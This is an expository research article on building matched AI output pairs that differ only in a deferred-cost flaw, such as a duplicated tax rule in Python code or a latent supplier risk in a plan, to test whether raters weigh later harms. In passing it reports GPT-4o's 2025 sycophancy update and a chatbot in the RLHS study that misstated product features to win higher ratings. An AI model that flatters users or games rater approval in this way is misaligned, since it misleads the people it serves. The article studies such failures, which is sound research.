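# Constructing matched AI output pairs that differ only in a deferred-cost flaw

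## What a matched pair is and which flaws count as deferred

Developers of AI systems often judge outputs by showing a rater, who may be a person or another AI model, one request and two outputs and asking which output is better. A matched pair is a pair of outputs built for research that respond to the same request and are as alike as possible except for one chosen flaw. If raters pick the version without the flaw more often than chance, they give the flaw some weight, and the size of the excess shows how much.

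Matched pairs are most useful for flaws that do no harm when the user first receives the work. For example, a program may give the right answers now but become hard to change later, or a plan may work well until a supplier fails. Raters usually judge such work when it arrives, long before the flaw causes harm, and it is an open question whether they consider that later harm at all.

### How comparisons become training

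The rater usually sees the two outputs side by side. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two answer scales. One has five points, with a tie in the middle. The other, which Anthropic used in its early work on the Claude models, has eight points and no tie, so the rater must prefer one output. Developers then discard most of this detail before training by reducing each answer to a "chosen" and a "rejected" output.

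They then fit a reward model, a second model that learns from these choices to give any output a score. The usual formula, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, traces to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952, connects the scores r with the choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, in which the language model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. If raters are indifferent to a flaw, it makes no difference to the scores, so this kind of training does nothing to remove it.

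### Why a judgment at handover can miss a later cost

A rater at handover has to predict what an output will lead to, and the output itself can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study of this with 200 people. Each participant shopped for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and relied on one of two chatbots for information. The researchers had trained the first chatbot on ratings of the conversation alone and the second on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. Straight after deciding, participants rated the first chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69. When they rated again, after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65 and the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on buyers' decisions to keep or return the product, was 0.64 for the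 first chatbot and 0.23 for the second.

This is good evidence that outputs rated equally at first can lead to unequal results later. It is weaker evidence about how much raters care about the future. The first chatbot sometimes misstated the product's features, and the shoppers could not see those features, so more careful reading would not have exposed the fault.

A commercial case supports the same conclusion. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users in small tests liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company attributes the flattery to a combination of changes, so the case does not isolate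 the effect of the ratings.

With code the delay can be much longer. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* and noted that problems such as duplicated code often cause no immediate failure, so reviewers easily overlook them. One developer in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described an "insidious" AI-written change that fixed the problem at hand but had a flaw the team noticed only after checking it in.

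Reviewers are wary of AI-written code, though. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they were to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed the automated checks. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated revision lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. But this wariness is about who wrote the code, so it would apply equally to a sound refactor and to one with a deferred-cost flaw. The ratings don't show whether reviewers can tell the two apart.

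### The definition, and the quantity sought

A matched pair consists of two answers to the same request, a clean version and a flawed version that contains one flaw the clean version lacks. Both have the same immediate quality, which is everything that benefits or harms the user at the time of rating, including whether the output is right, how much of the request it covers, how fast it runs and how easy it is to follow. They also share the same surface cues, which are features such as length, layout, tone, visible effort and confidence that sway raters regardless of substance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Some features count as both immediate quality and surface cues; a clear layout, for example, helps the user and also makes a good impression. The builder doesn't need to sort these features, because immediate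 quality and surface cues must both match.

The quantity sought is the average change in preference when only the flaw changes. For raters who give scores s, it is

effect = average of [s(clean version) − s(flawed version)]

over many pairs and raters. For raters who only choose, the counterpart is the share of choices that go to the clean version minus one half, provided that each version appears equally often in first place. If 600 of 1,000 choices go to the clean version, the flaw has moved preference by 10 percentage points, or by 0.41 on the scale of the reward-model formula. The average is needed because single choices are noisy and because the same flaw matters more in some requests than in others. In practice an editor who inserts a flaw tends to disturb other things as well, for which a formal estimate from rewritten texts can correct. An effect near zero is also ambiguous, since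 raters may have missed the flaw or may have seen it and discounted it.

The design has precedents. Linguists use minimal pairs such as "bat" and "pat" to show that a single difference in sound changes the meaning, and researchers test language models with sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", which differ in one point of grammar. In hiring studies, economists and sociologists send employers applications with equal qualifications and vary only the name or some other sign of group membership, so that a gap in replies measures discrimination. Unlike a fair employer, who should treat both applications the same, a rater who cares about the user's future should rate the output with the deferred-cost flaw lower.

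### Why ordinary pairs rarely serve

*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes the standard procedure as drawing two independent random samples from one model for the same prompt. The two outputs may differ in approach, length, wording and correctness all at once. Developers often want such differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends drawing responses from several models at several levels of randomness, because it considers preferences between similar responses uninformative. It also recommends discarding pairs on which fewer than 70 percent of annotators agree. With the three annotators it proposes, a two-to-one vote is 67 percent, so only unanimous pairs are kept. If raters overlook a subtle flaw and choose at random, all three will agree only one time in four, and their agreement will be unrelated to the flaw.

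Even when developers build a pair around a single feature, the two outputs differ in other ways. Lambert describes asking a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asking again without the rule. The poems differ in nearly every line as well as in whether they follow the rule, and Lambert finds the second one worse anyway.

Research on code has come closer to matched pairs. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 developers choose between programs. In the pairs that tested correctness, a language model wrote the wrong program and a human wrote the right one, so the programs differed in authorship as well as in the fault. For general preference, the researchers sampled eight solutions per task and kept the two that differed most in wording. In the security pairs, which are the closest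 to matched, a model repaired a known vulnerability and a security analyser confirmed the repair. The majority vote of three developers was right on 59.7 percent of the security pairs and 84.9 percent of the correctness pairs, and no developer reported low confidence on either. Chance would give 50 percent, so the security result suggests that experienced people can do only slightly better than guessing when a fault does no harm until somebody attacks. However, the repaired program could also differ from the original in length and layout, so the developers may have made some of those choices for other reasons.

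*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) goes a step further by using code preferences that don't affect correctness. But correctness is only part of immediate quality. One of the preferences concerns how running time grows with input size, and a slow program can cause problems for the user on the first day.

Records of real reviews have the same difficulty. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that changes by AI agents in one Python project scored 1.87 times as high on redundancy as human changes. It also found that reviewers across a larger set of projects showed fewer negative emotions towards the agents' work. The researchers infer that plausible-looking code hides the redundancy. That may be right, but agents' changes can differ from human ones in many other ways, any of which could explain the reviewers' reactions.

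### Principal and interest

Software engineers have terms for deferred costs. Technical debt is a shortcut in code that works now but makes later changes slower, more expensive or riskier. *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, a page on Ward Cunningham's site, traces the metaphor to a 1992 report on a large financial application. The principal is the work needed to remove the shortcut, and the interest is the extra work the shortcut causes for as long as it stays.

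Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) gives the example of a new feature that would take four days in well-organised code but takes six in confusing code, so the interest is two days. Tidying the code first takes five days, which is a loss for a single feature (nine days against six) but a small gain for three similar features (17 days against 18).

Fowler adds that the metaphor is imperfect, because a bank charges interest as time passes, whereas technical debt adds work only when somebody has to work on that part of the code. The expected cost is therefore the size of the interest multiplied by its probability. *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021) defines this probability as the likelihood that unpaid debt will make other work more expensive over some period, so the figure means little unless the period is given.

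In ordinary projects, a team can be right to take on technical debt because the shortcut gets the software out sooner. That justification doesn't apply to a matched pair, because both versions are finished and arrive at the same time, and the clean one requires nothing extra from the user. The rater has no initial saving (the principal) to weigh against the extra work expected later (the interest), so any expected interest counts against the flawed version.

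### Four conditions for a deferred-cost flaw

A deferred-cost flaw is a fault that does no harm at handover and causes a cost later. The term covers technical debt in code and also latent risk in plans, a weakness that does harm only if a later event occurs. A flaw has to meet four conditions:

1. It is harmless at handover. For every present use that the request covers, both versions give the user the same results for the same effort.
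2. It has a stated later cost. The builder writes down the triggering event, the delay, the probability, the size and who bears it.
3. A careful reader could find it in the material that the rater sees.
4. The builder can add it or remove it alone.

Under the second condition, a warning from an automatic code checker counts as a deferred-cost flaw only when the builder can name the event that would make the problem harmful. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran such checkers on 302,600 AI-authored changes and found 484,366 issues. About nine in ten were code smells, patterns that hint at trouble with later maintenance, and 22.7 percent of the issues they could track were still present in the latest version of the project. But Wiese (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, warns that what these checkers report is often of low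 relevance and may do no damage at all.

The record should name the bearer, the person who suffers from the flaw, because that person is often not the rater. Wiese distinguishes technical debt from other work by asking who suffers and who would pay for a repair. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) describes fairness debts that fall on people outside the project. A rater who expects to maintain the code may well choose differently from one who will never see it again.

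In the third condition, "careful" must be defined by a level of skill and an amount of time. The developers in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each comparison. Raters who work at that pace would not find a flaw that takes an expert an hour to find.

### Five test cases

If one program in a pair fails a test that came with the request, the flaw is a defect in immediate quality and does not count as deferred. The program is already wrong for some input, and a rater may reject it without considering later consequences. A missing test can count as a deferred flaw if the request did not ask for one. Wiese lists insufficient test coverage as a type of technical debt, and a program without tests may work correctly until somebody changes it.

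Ugly formatting is a less clear case because it can be technical debt without being a deferred-cost flaw. Wiese counts unreadable code as debt, and such code does slow down whoever changes it later. But it also slows down the rater at handover, and its untidy look is a surface cue, so a preference for the tidy version would not be evidence of concern for the future.

A flaw that no rater could detect doesn't qualify either, for a different reason. Suppose two software libraries are equally reputable, but the maintainer of one will abandon it next year without warning. A program that relies on that library has a real deferred cost, and the person building the pair can easily swap one library for the other. But raters would split evenly between the two programs however much they cared about the future. The same flaw would qualify if the maintainer had announced the plan in documentation that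 the rater sees.

A shortcut in a script that the user will throw away tomorrow doesn't count as a deferred flaw. Nobody will change the script again, so the shortcut will never cause extra work, and a rater is right to ignore it. Wiese makes the same point about old systems that await replacement. The same shortcut does count if the user plans to run the script every month and extend it. Whether a flaw is deferred depends on the request as much as on the output, so the builder has to state in the request how long the work is expected to be used. Otherwise raters will guess, and a disagreement about lifetimes will look like a disagreement about the flaw.

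The tax rate hard-coded in several places meets all four conditions. Say that a shop wants a billing program which it will use for years. The flawed version contains the figure 0.20 in five separate functions. The clean version defines the rate once, under a name, and the five functions refer to that name. Both print the same invoices today, any programmer who reads the code can see the repeated figure, and a few small edits turn one version into the other. The trouble comes when the government changes the rate. A developer then has to find every copy and, as Huang and colleagues warn about duplicated logic in general, may correct one and miss another. With invented figures, the builder's record could look like this:

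| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering event | The government changes the tax rate |
| Delay | Up to two years after handover |
| Probability | 25 percent within those two years |
| Size | Four extra hours of work, and wrong invoices if a copy escapes notice |
| Who bears it | The developer who maintains the program, then the shop and its customers |

The expected extra work is a quarter of four hours, or one hour, not counting any wrong invoices. That is small enough that a slight advantage today in one version could reasonably outweigh it, so the two versions must be equally good today for the choice to depend on the tax rate.

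## Building code pairs with and without technical debt

There are four ways to get two versions of a program that differ in technical debt. A builder can worsen good code, improve bad code, take the code from before and after a real clean-up, or have two authors write the same program separately. Current AI models make it fairly easy to produce the two versions, but it is harder to make sure that both do the same thing today and to find out what else differs between them.

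### What passing the same tests proves

Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same observable results for the same inputs. Nobody can try every input, so builders run the same tests on both versions. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, advises treating a pass only as "evidence of tested behavior".

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how often tests miss changes in a program's behavior. They asked six language models, including GPT-4o, to simplify or speed up short Python programs, and to leave alone any program they could not change safely. The researchers used differential fuzzing, running each original and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 machine-generated inputs and comparing the outputs. Of 3,538 rewrites,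 933 gave a different output at least once, and 202 of these had passed every test that came with the program. If all the rewrites whose outputs matched also passed their tests, about 7 percent of the rewrites that passed still behaved differently on at least one input.

A dataset with 21 tests per problem missed about the same share of faulty rewrites as one with three, so having more tests did not help. The six models are old, and newer ones probably produce fewer faulty rewrites, but fuzzing a small program takes little compute, and a builder has little reason to skip it.

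Correctness tests also don't show whether both versions run equally fast, which is part of immediate quality. In *Understanding the Energy Impact of Software Refactoring*, Wang, Li and Tan (2026) replaced an ordinary Java loop with a chain of built-in list operations that returns the same names in the same order. Running time rose by 16 percent and energy use by 13 percent. Only 7.5 percent of 481 real refactorings from public projects measurably changed energy use, so the problem is not common, but the builder has to time both versions to rule it out.

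### Degrading clean code

This route starts from a well-kept program with good tests. Trivedi and Schmitt, two researchers at the company SonarSource, describe it in most detail: Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, built pairs of whole code repositories with the help of coding agents, AI models that read files, edit them and run commands on their own. Their degrading pipeline, Slopify, has three phases, each with a fresh agent:

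1. **Build.** The agent gets the program to compile and its tests to pass, and writes down the commands that worked.
2. **Explore.** The agent goes through the folders and leaves a summary in each one worth degrading.
3. **Transform.** The agent works through those folders and introduces problems from a chosen list. It reruns the tests after every pass, and the pipeline rejects any pass that breaks them.

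The list comes from the rules of SonarQube, an analyser that scans code for patterns likely to cause trouble. The aim was code that a team without reviews might plausibly have written, not sabotage. The agents copied logic into several places, merged small functions into the larger ones that used them, added dead code (code that never runs) and sometimes joined whole modules into one file.

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmellBench*, use the same method but insert one named code smell per case. They took seven popular Python projects and kept only files longer than 500 lines. An agent looked for functions where a given smell would fit and inserted it. The researchers ran up to ten relevant tests for each function involved, sent failures back to the agent for repair, and dropped the case if the tests failed again. This left 294 pairs, each with a clean and a smelly version of the code,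 across seven kinds of smell.

SmellBench comes closer to a matched pair, because the builder knows which flaw was added. But an average case still involves about 230 changed lines, which is a lot for a rater to review. The clean side may also contain technical debt, since Lin and colleagues note that oversized classes may already exist in the original projects.

Degrading code to introduce the intended flaw also tends to change its length, comments and overall complexity. An agent that merges functions will often delete the comments that described them, and an agent that copies logic makes the file longer.

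### Cleaning up messy code

Here the builder starts with a program that has become untidy over the years and lets an agent repair it. In Trivedi and Schmitt's cleaning pipeline, Vibeclean, one agent again gets the build and the tests working. A second agent receives the analyser's warnings, each tied to a stretch of code. It works through one module at a time, editing until the warnings disappear and then running the tests. It removed dead branches and commented-out code, gave repeated text strings a single definition, and split some very large functions into named parts. It declined to change a handful of the largest structures.

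The security pairs in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* also came from this direction, since a model repaired known vulnerabilities.

Some repairs introduce other differences between the two versions. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) applied a cleaning tool to 50 Python projects and reran their tests. One common code smell is a function with too many parameters. The tool fixed this by writing a new function that takes the parameters as a single bundle, but the existing tests still called the old function, so the tool kept it as an adapter in front of the new one. The clean version therefore has an extra layer that exists only so that the tests will run, and a rater could reasonably dislike it.

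Cleaning up flawed code may also break programs more often than adding debt to clean code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI refactoring broke healthy code significantly less often than unhealthy code. This gives limited support for starting from clean code, because the agents were refactoring, and deliberately worsening code may carry other risks.

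A good reason to use both directions is that an AI agent has edited the flawed version in a degraded pair and the clean version in a cleaned pair. If raters prefer the clean version in both kinds of pair, a liking or dislike for the agent's style can't be the explanation.

### Taking both sides of a real refactoring

Open-source projects record every change, so someone building pairs can take the code from just before and just after a refactoring. This is attractive because real developers wrote both versions and thought the change worth making.

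Unfortunately, developers rarely make one change at a time. *How Much Can a Behavior-Preserving Changeset Be Decomposed into Refactoring Operations?* (2025) uses "floss refactoring" to mean tidying code in the middle of other work, which can put both in one commit. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) examined 128 human-written patches for reported issues and found refactoring mixed into 47 of them.

To filter such a history, Wang and colleagues first discarded changes that merged two lines of development, and changes that edited the tests, because the two versions would then have to meet different standards. Both versions had to compile and pass the same tests, and the tests had to run the lines that the developers had changed. Two annotators then read each of the 543 candidates that passed these automatic checks. They threw out 62, about one in nine, because the change was not a pure refactoring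 but also fixed a bug, added a feature or altered the program's logic. The reading took about 120 hours of work, or 13 minutes per candidate.

Xu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *SWE-Refactor*, automated most of this. One tool compares the structure of the code before and after a change to recognise refactorings, and another rejects changes that contain anything else. Xu and colleagues then compiled the projects and ran their full test suites. This left 1,099 refactorings from 18 Java projects, and a manual check of 200 found none that contained other changes. *SemaDiff* (2026) warns, however, that a refactoring can break the link between a program and its unit tests, so passing them gives only limited assurance.

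A more basic difficulty is that a refactoring need not reduce technical debt. SWE-Refactor covers operations such as moving a method to another class, and Xu and colleagues point out that developers refactor mainly because requirements have changed, less often to remove a code smell. Whoever builds the pairs still has to identify a later event that would make the old version more work to deal with, and many recorded refactorings may have no such event.

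### Two authors, one specification

The last method needs only a specification and a set of tests. Two people, or a person and a model, each write the program independently, and the builder keeps the pairs in which both programs pass the tests.

*Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compared Java programs from four language models with solutions to the same tasks by textbook authors and professional programmers. The models' programs had 63 percent more code smells on average, with increases ranging from 42 percent for Falcon to 85 percent for Codex. Someone building pairs will therefore easily find differences in technical debt between model-written and human-written solutions.

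But human-written and model-written code also differ in other ways. Earlier work by the same group found that ChatGPT's programs were more complex than human ones, and *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, quotes a finding that model-written code tends to be "shorter yet more complicated" than standard solutions. These pairs are as realistic as two ordinary outputs but have the same drawback. Of the four kinds of pair, they are the least useful for learning why a rater preferred one version.

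### What the SonarSource pairs showed

Trivedi and Schmitt used their pairs to find out whether a coding agent works better in clean code, so no rater compared the two sides of a pair. Their May 2026 study is still the fullest test of how well such pairs can be matched. It has six pairs, three from each pipeline. Half come from public projects and half from SonarSource's private code, which the tested model could not have seen in training.

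| Repository | Pipeline | Thousand lines of code (clean / messy) | Analyser warnings (clean / messy) | Complexity per thousand lines (clean / messy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sonar-sca | Degrading | 128.8 / 136.7 | 94 / 2,825 | 30.6 / 56.5 |
| sonar-caas-poc | Degrading | 26.2 / 31.5 | 16 / 855 | 179.8 / 218.9 |
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | Degrading | 45.6 / 38.4 | 199 / 1,319 | 34.0 / 216.5 |
| commons-bcel | Cleaning | 55.1 / 54.8 | 694 / 2,711 | 102.8 / 108.3 |
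| genie | Cleaning | 118.8 / 116.7 | 152 / 1,262 | 22.2 / 23.5 |
| ckan | Cleaning | 133.4 / 132.1 | 1,006 / 3,632 | 69.3 / 76.5 |

Complexity here is a score that rises with branching and nesting. The cleaning pipeline kept the length within 2 percent and lowered complexity only a little. The degrading pipeline changed the length by 6 to 20 percent, in one case downwards, and raised complexity more than sixfold in the worst case. The cleaned pairs are much better for somebody who wants pairs that look alike.

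The researchers wrote 33 programming tasks for these repositories. Thirteen led the agent through a single dense region of code, and 14 needed changes in several modules. The other six were simple calibration tasks in code that was identical on both sides. Each task description specified only the desired external behaviour and named no files. Hidden tests then checked for that behaviour. Before accepting a task, the researchers confirmed that a reference solution passed those tests on both sides and that the unmodified program failed them. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did every task ten times on each side, for a total of 660 trials, and was not told which side it was on.

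The agent succeeded about equally often on clean and messy code, with average pass rates of 0.913 and 0.921 respectively. On clean code, it read 7.1 percent fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and produced 8.5 percent fewer. It also returned 33.8 percent less often to files it had already edited.

The token result is fragile. Excluding the calibration tasks, the agent used fewer tokens on clean code in 16 tasks and more in 11, and 27 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 44 percent of the time. The calibration tasks should have shown no difference, but the agent used 3.8 percent more input tokens on the clean side, a gap over half the size of the main effect. Input token use also varied widely between identical runs, with the highest of ten typically 2.5 times the lowest. The drop in revisits is more convincing because it appeared in all six repositories,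 ranging from 7 percent in ckan to 69 percent in commons-bcel.

Two of the tasks suggest why the token results were so mixed. In commons-bcel, the cleaning agent replaced two huge functions with short ones that pass the work to named helpers. The coding agent could search for the right helper, and it used 35 percent fewer input tokens on the clean version. In genie, the cleaning agent added helpers around the central logic but left that logic unchanged. The coding agent had more code to look through and could not find anything more easily, so it used 8 percent more input tokens on the clean version.

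#### The comment check

The degrading agent had also deleted comments. In sonar-caas-poc, the clean version had 8,205 more comment lines than the messy one, a difference equal to nearly a third of the clean version's lines of code. Comments can guide an agent to the right place, but reading them uses tokens, so the difference could have shifted the result in either direction.

Trivedi and Schmitt therefore evened out the comments in four pairs and reran the tasks. They deleted redundant comments on the heavier side, restored descriptions that only one side had lost, and removed markers such as "TODO" from both. In sonar-caas-poc, the gap shrank to 223 lines. The agent had used 1.2 percent more input tokens on the clean code than on the messy code, and now used 18.0 percent fewer. Some of that came from shorter files, but after Trivedi and Schmitt adjusted for the length of the files the agent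 read, it was still 13.0 percent fewer. In sonar-sca, where the gap had been 1,281 lines, the difference went from +1.3 to −8.5 percent. The difference barely changed in the two pairs whose comments were similar from the start.

The researchers ran only five repetitions and did much of the editing by hand, and they decline to conclude that their main result was too low. The check is still alarming for anyone building matched pairs, because an accidental difference in comments apparently hid most of the effect in one pair even though both sides had passed their tests. A similar difference could just as easily create a false effect in another pair.

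#### How far to trust it

SonarSource sells SonarQube, the analyser used to define "clean" in this study. Its employees chose the repositories, built both sides of each pair and wrote the tasks. They acknowledge that any bias in their choice of tasks would carry over into the findings. The equal pass rates count in the study's favour, because a company selling such a tool would hardly hope for that result.

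A bigger worry is that cleanliness is measured by the number of warnings, not by later costs. Paul and colleagues describe a study in which two annotators checked a sample of the issues flagged by SonarQube and a similar tool, and both agreed with the tool on only 62.7 percent of them. The two sides of each pair also differ by many warnings, from 839 in sonar-caas-poc to 2,731 in sonar-sca, so if a rater did prefer one side, nobody could tell which warnings were responsible.

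### Editing one thing at a time

Trivedi and Schmitt cite two studies that avoid this problem by changing a single property of a short program.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, changed only the names in the code. They replaced them with placeholders such as "var1", strings that look nearly identical, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, or names that suggest the wrong purpose. The programs ran as before, but GPT-4o's score for summarising what a class was for fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On solutions to programming contests, where names are often only one or two letters long, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Models also became worse at predicting a program's output, even though the output doesn't depend on names.

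Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, edited each of 12 Java classes in three separate ways. In one version they deleted the comments, in another they renamed variables and methods after vegetables and spices, and in a third they fixed the problems SonarQube flagged. Nine language models then each scored every version for readability ten times.

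The vegetable names lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores the most, by between 20 and 78 percent depending on the class. SonarQube registered no change and kept its top rating, so a pair with equal analyser counts can look very different to a reader. Deleting comments lowered some scores but left most unchanged. Fixing the flagged problems also made little difference, which Simões and Venson call disappointing.

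In the last finding, the models were asked about readability, and many of the flagged problems have little to do with it, so the result doesn't show that models are insensitive to debt. The two studies do establish that names have a large effect on how a program looks today, so a builder has to keep them the same in both versions.

Even these simple edits had side effects. When Simões and Venson deleted comments, SonarQube issued more warnings, because one of its rules requires public methods to have a description.

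### Which kinds of debt survive matching

Ugly formatting, poor names and deeply nested conditions are debts that slow down even the first reader, so they disappear once the builder makes the two versions equally easy to read. Dead code may be harmless today, but it makes the program longer, so the two versions are harder to match in length.

The debts that remain are those in which every line looks fine and the trouble lies in how the lines relate to each other or to the outside world:

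| Kind of debt | Example | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated business rule | Four functions each contain the tax calculation | The rule changes and somebody misses a copy |
| Hidden dependency | A report is right only because another module happens to sort the data first | Somebody removes the sorting and the report is wrong |
| Hard-coded assumption | A price calculation relies on every currency having cents | The shop starts selling in yen |

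SmellBench offers some indirect evidence for this division. One of its smells is "shotgun surgery", in which one change requires edits in many scattered places, as with a duplicated rule. All the models repaired it badly. These cases involved 5.7 files on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed only 2.7. The same models did well on "deep inlining", where somebody has folded a chain of small functions into one long one. An agent can see the long function in one place but has to piece the scattered rule together. But Lin and colleagues told the agents which smell to look for and in which files, so the scores measure skill at repair. Noticing the smell unprompted may be harder still.

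Reviewers may work harder on code with technical debt without objecting to it. In an exploratory analysis, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* found that AI agents needed more turns to review unhealthy code but raised no more comments.

A debt can also be as small as one line. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied single outdated lines in the file of standing instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time. They usually recovered, so the outcome didn't suffer, but they did extra work. They mentioned where the wrong path had come from in only 2 of 133 runs. A line that is correct at handover and will go out of date when somebody moves a folder would qualify as a deferred flaw, unlike a line that is already outdated, which causes extra work from the first day.

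The duplicated rule is the easiest of the three kinds in the table to build, and it needs no unusual code. It is also realistic. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites an analysis of changed lines which found that the share of copied and pasted code rose over the period studied.

### A billing module, edit by edit

The billing program with the repeated tax rate can shrink to four short functions. The shop's website needs the taxed price of a single item, and its office needs invoices, quotes for repairs and prices for renewed subscriptions. Tax is 20 percent. This is the clean version, in Python:

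```python
# Amounts are whole cents. Results include tax, to the nearest cent.

def add_tax_and_round(net):
    return (net * 120 + 50) // 100

def invoice_total(prices):
    net = sum(prices)
    return add_tax_and_round(net)

def repair_quote(hours, hourly_fee):
    net = hours * hourly_fee
    return add_tax_and_round(net)

def renewal_price(monthly_fee, months):
    net = monthly_fee * months
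    return add_tax_and_round(net)
```

The first function contains the whole tax rule. It multiplies the amount by 120 and divides by 100 to add the tax. The two slashes discard any fraction of a cent, so the function adds 50 before dividing to round to the nearest cent. The other three functions each calculate an amount before tax and pass it to the first.

To plant the flaw, the builder makes the same edit three times, in `invoice_total`, then `repair_quote`, then `renewal_price`. Each time, the formula takes the place of the call to `add_tax_and_round`. The builder reruns the tests after every edit, as in the SonarSource pipeline. This is the flawed version:

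```python
# Amounts are whole cents. Results include tax, to the nearest cent.

def add_tax_and_round(net):
    return (net * 120 + 50) // 100

def invoice_total(prices):
    net = sum(prices)
    return (net * 120 + 50) // 100

def repair_quote(hours, hourly_fee):
    net = hours * hourly_fee
    return (net * 120 + 50) // 100

def renewal_price(monthly_fee, months):
    net = monthly_fee * months
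    return (net * 120 + 50) // 100
```

**Behaviour.** Four tests cover the four functions, and both versions give the same answers:

| Test | Result in both versions |
|---|---|
| `add_tax_and_round(1000)` | 1200 |
| `invoice_total([333, 333, 333])` | 1199 |
| `repair_quote(3, 4500)` | 16200 |
| `renewal_price(799, 12)` | 11506 |

The invoice test is meant to catch an editor who, while tidying the function, accidentally starts taxing and rounding each item separately, which is a likely mistake. Three items at 3.33 come to 9.99, or 11.99 with tax. Taxed and rounded separately, each item comes to 4.00, for a total of 12.00. With rounder prices, the two totals would match and the test would miss the change.

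A fuzzer can then run both versions on a few thousand random amounts to check that their outputs match. The program is small enough to confirm this by reading too, since each edit replaces a call with exactly the computation the called function performs, on a variable of the same name. The outputs could differ only if other code replaced `add_tax_and_round` while the program was running.

Each version has 16 lines, counting blank ones. Excluding line breaks, the clean version has 408 characters and the flawed one has 411. The functions, their names and the comment are identical. The versions match this closely because the website needs `add_tax_and_round` in any case. If the builder had added a helper just for the clean version, that version would have been longer, and the flawed one would have needed padding to match.

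The clean version makes one extra function call for each invoice, quote or renewal. The call takes well under a microsecond on an ordinary computer, so no user would notice.

The comment at the top mentions tax without giving the rate. A more helpful comment above each function, such as "includes 20% tax", would spoil the pair, because the clean version would then have a debt of its own, with four comments to correct when the rate changed.

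The two versions still differ slightly in **ease of reading**. The last line of `invoice_total` describes its purpose in words in the clean version and gives a formula in the flawed one, though the formula lets readers see the calculation without looking elsewhere. The shared comment explains the formula, but the builder has to test whether raters find the two versions equally clear.

Any programmer who reads through the flawed version can see that it repeats the same formula four times. If the tax rises to 21 percent, the clean version needs one edit, from 120 to 121, and the flawed version needs four. If a developer forgets to update `renewal_price`, the program will keep running without an error message but charge 115.06 instead of 116.01 for the subscription in the last test.

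## Building pairs of plans and advice with and without a latent risk

In a matched pair of plans, the flaw is a latent risk that does harm only if a later event occurs. Nobody can try both plans on identical copies of the same company, so reviewers have to rely on careful reading to check much of what tests would check in code.

### Why plans are harder than code

A plan's present behaviour is its steps, the people who carry them out, its cost and its finish date. Someone building a pair can compare these line by line, but has no test suite to check that two differently worded steps have the same effect.

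It is also harder to agree on what counts as a flaw. Buying from one supplier is riskier than buying from two but often cheaper and simpler, so a sensible manager may accept the risk. The right choice can depend on facts the plan leaves out, such as how soon another supplier could deliver. A rater who picks the riskier plan may have thought about the future and reached a different conclusion from the builder.

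A blatant flaw would avoid this dispute, but nearly every rater would reject it. *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge research proposals, replaced the datasets and metrics in 100 good proposals with ones from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 approved 77 percent of the originals and 1 percent of the altered versions, although it still approved many weak proposals with subtler, natural flaws. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) paired sound advice with harmful advice in eight fields, including medicine and law. An unmodified reward model did not score the harmful answer higher in any of 799 pairs. Flaws like these can't separate raters who care about the future from raters who don't. The builder needs a flaw that is easy to overlook but that experts agree is a mistake once someone points it out.

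### Plan first, edit second

The most reliable way to plant such a risk is to decide on the flaw before touching the text:

1. List the facts of a sound plan, such as each step, date, cost and person responsible.
2. Choose one fact to change.
3. Write down the flaw, the later event that makes it harmful, and the damage.
4. Edit only the sentences that carry that fact.

The builder can use the list to find where each fact appears and to check afterwards that nothing else has changed. Writing down the consequence early filters out changes that make a plan different without making it worse. It also helps limit the edit to substance, since a model that invents a flaw while rewriting may also change the style.

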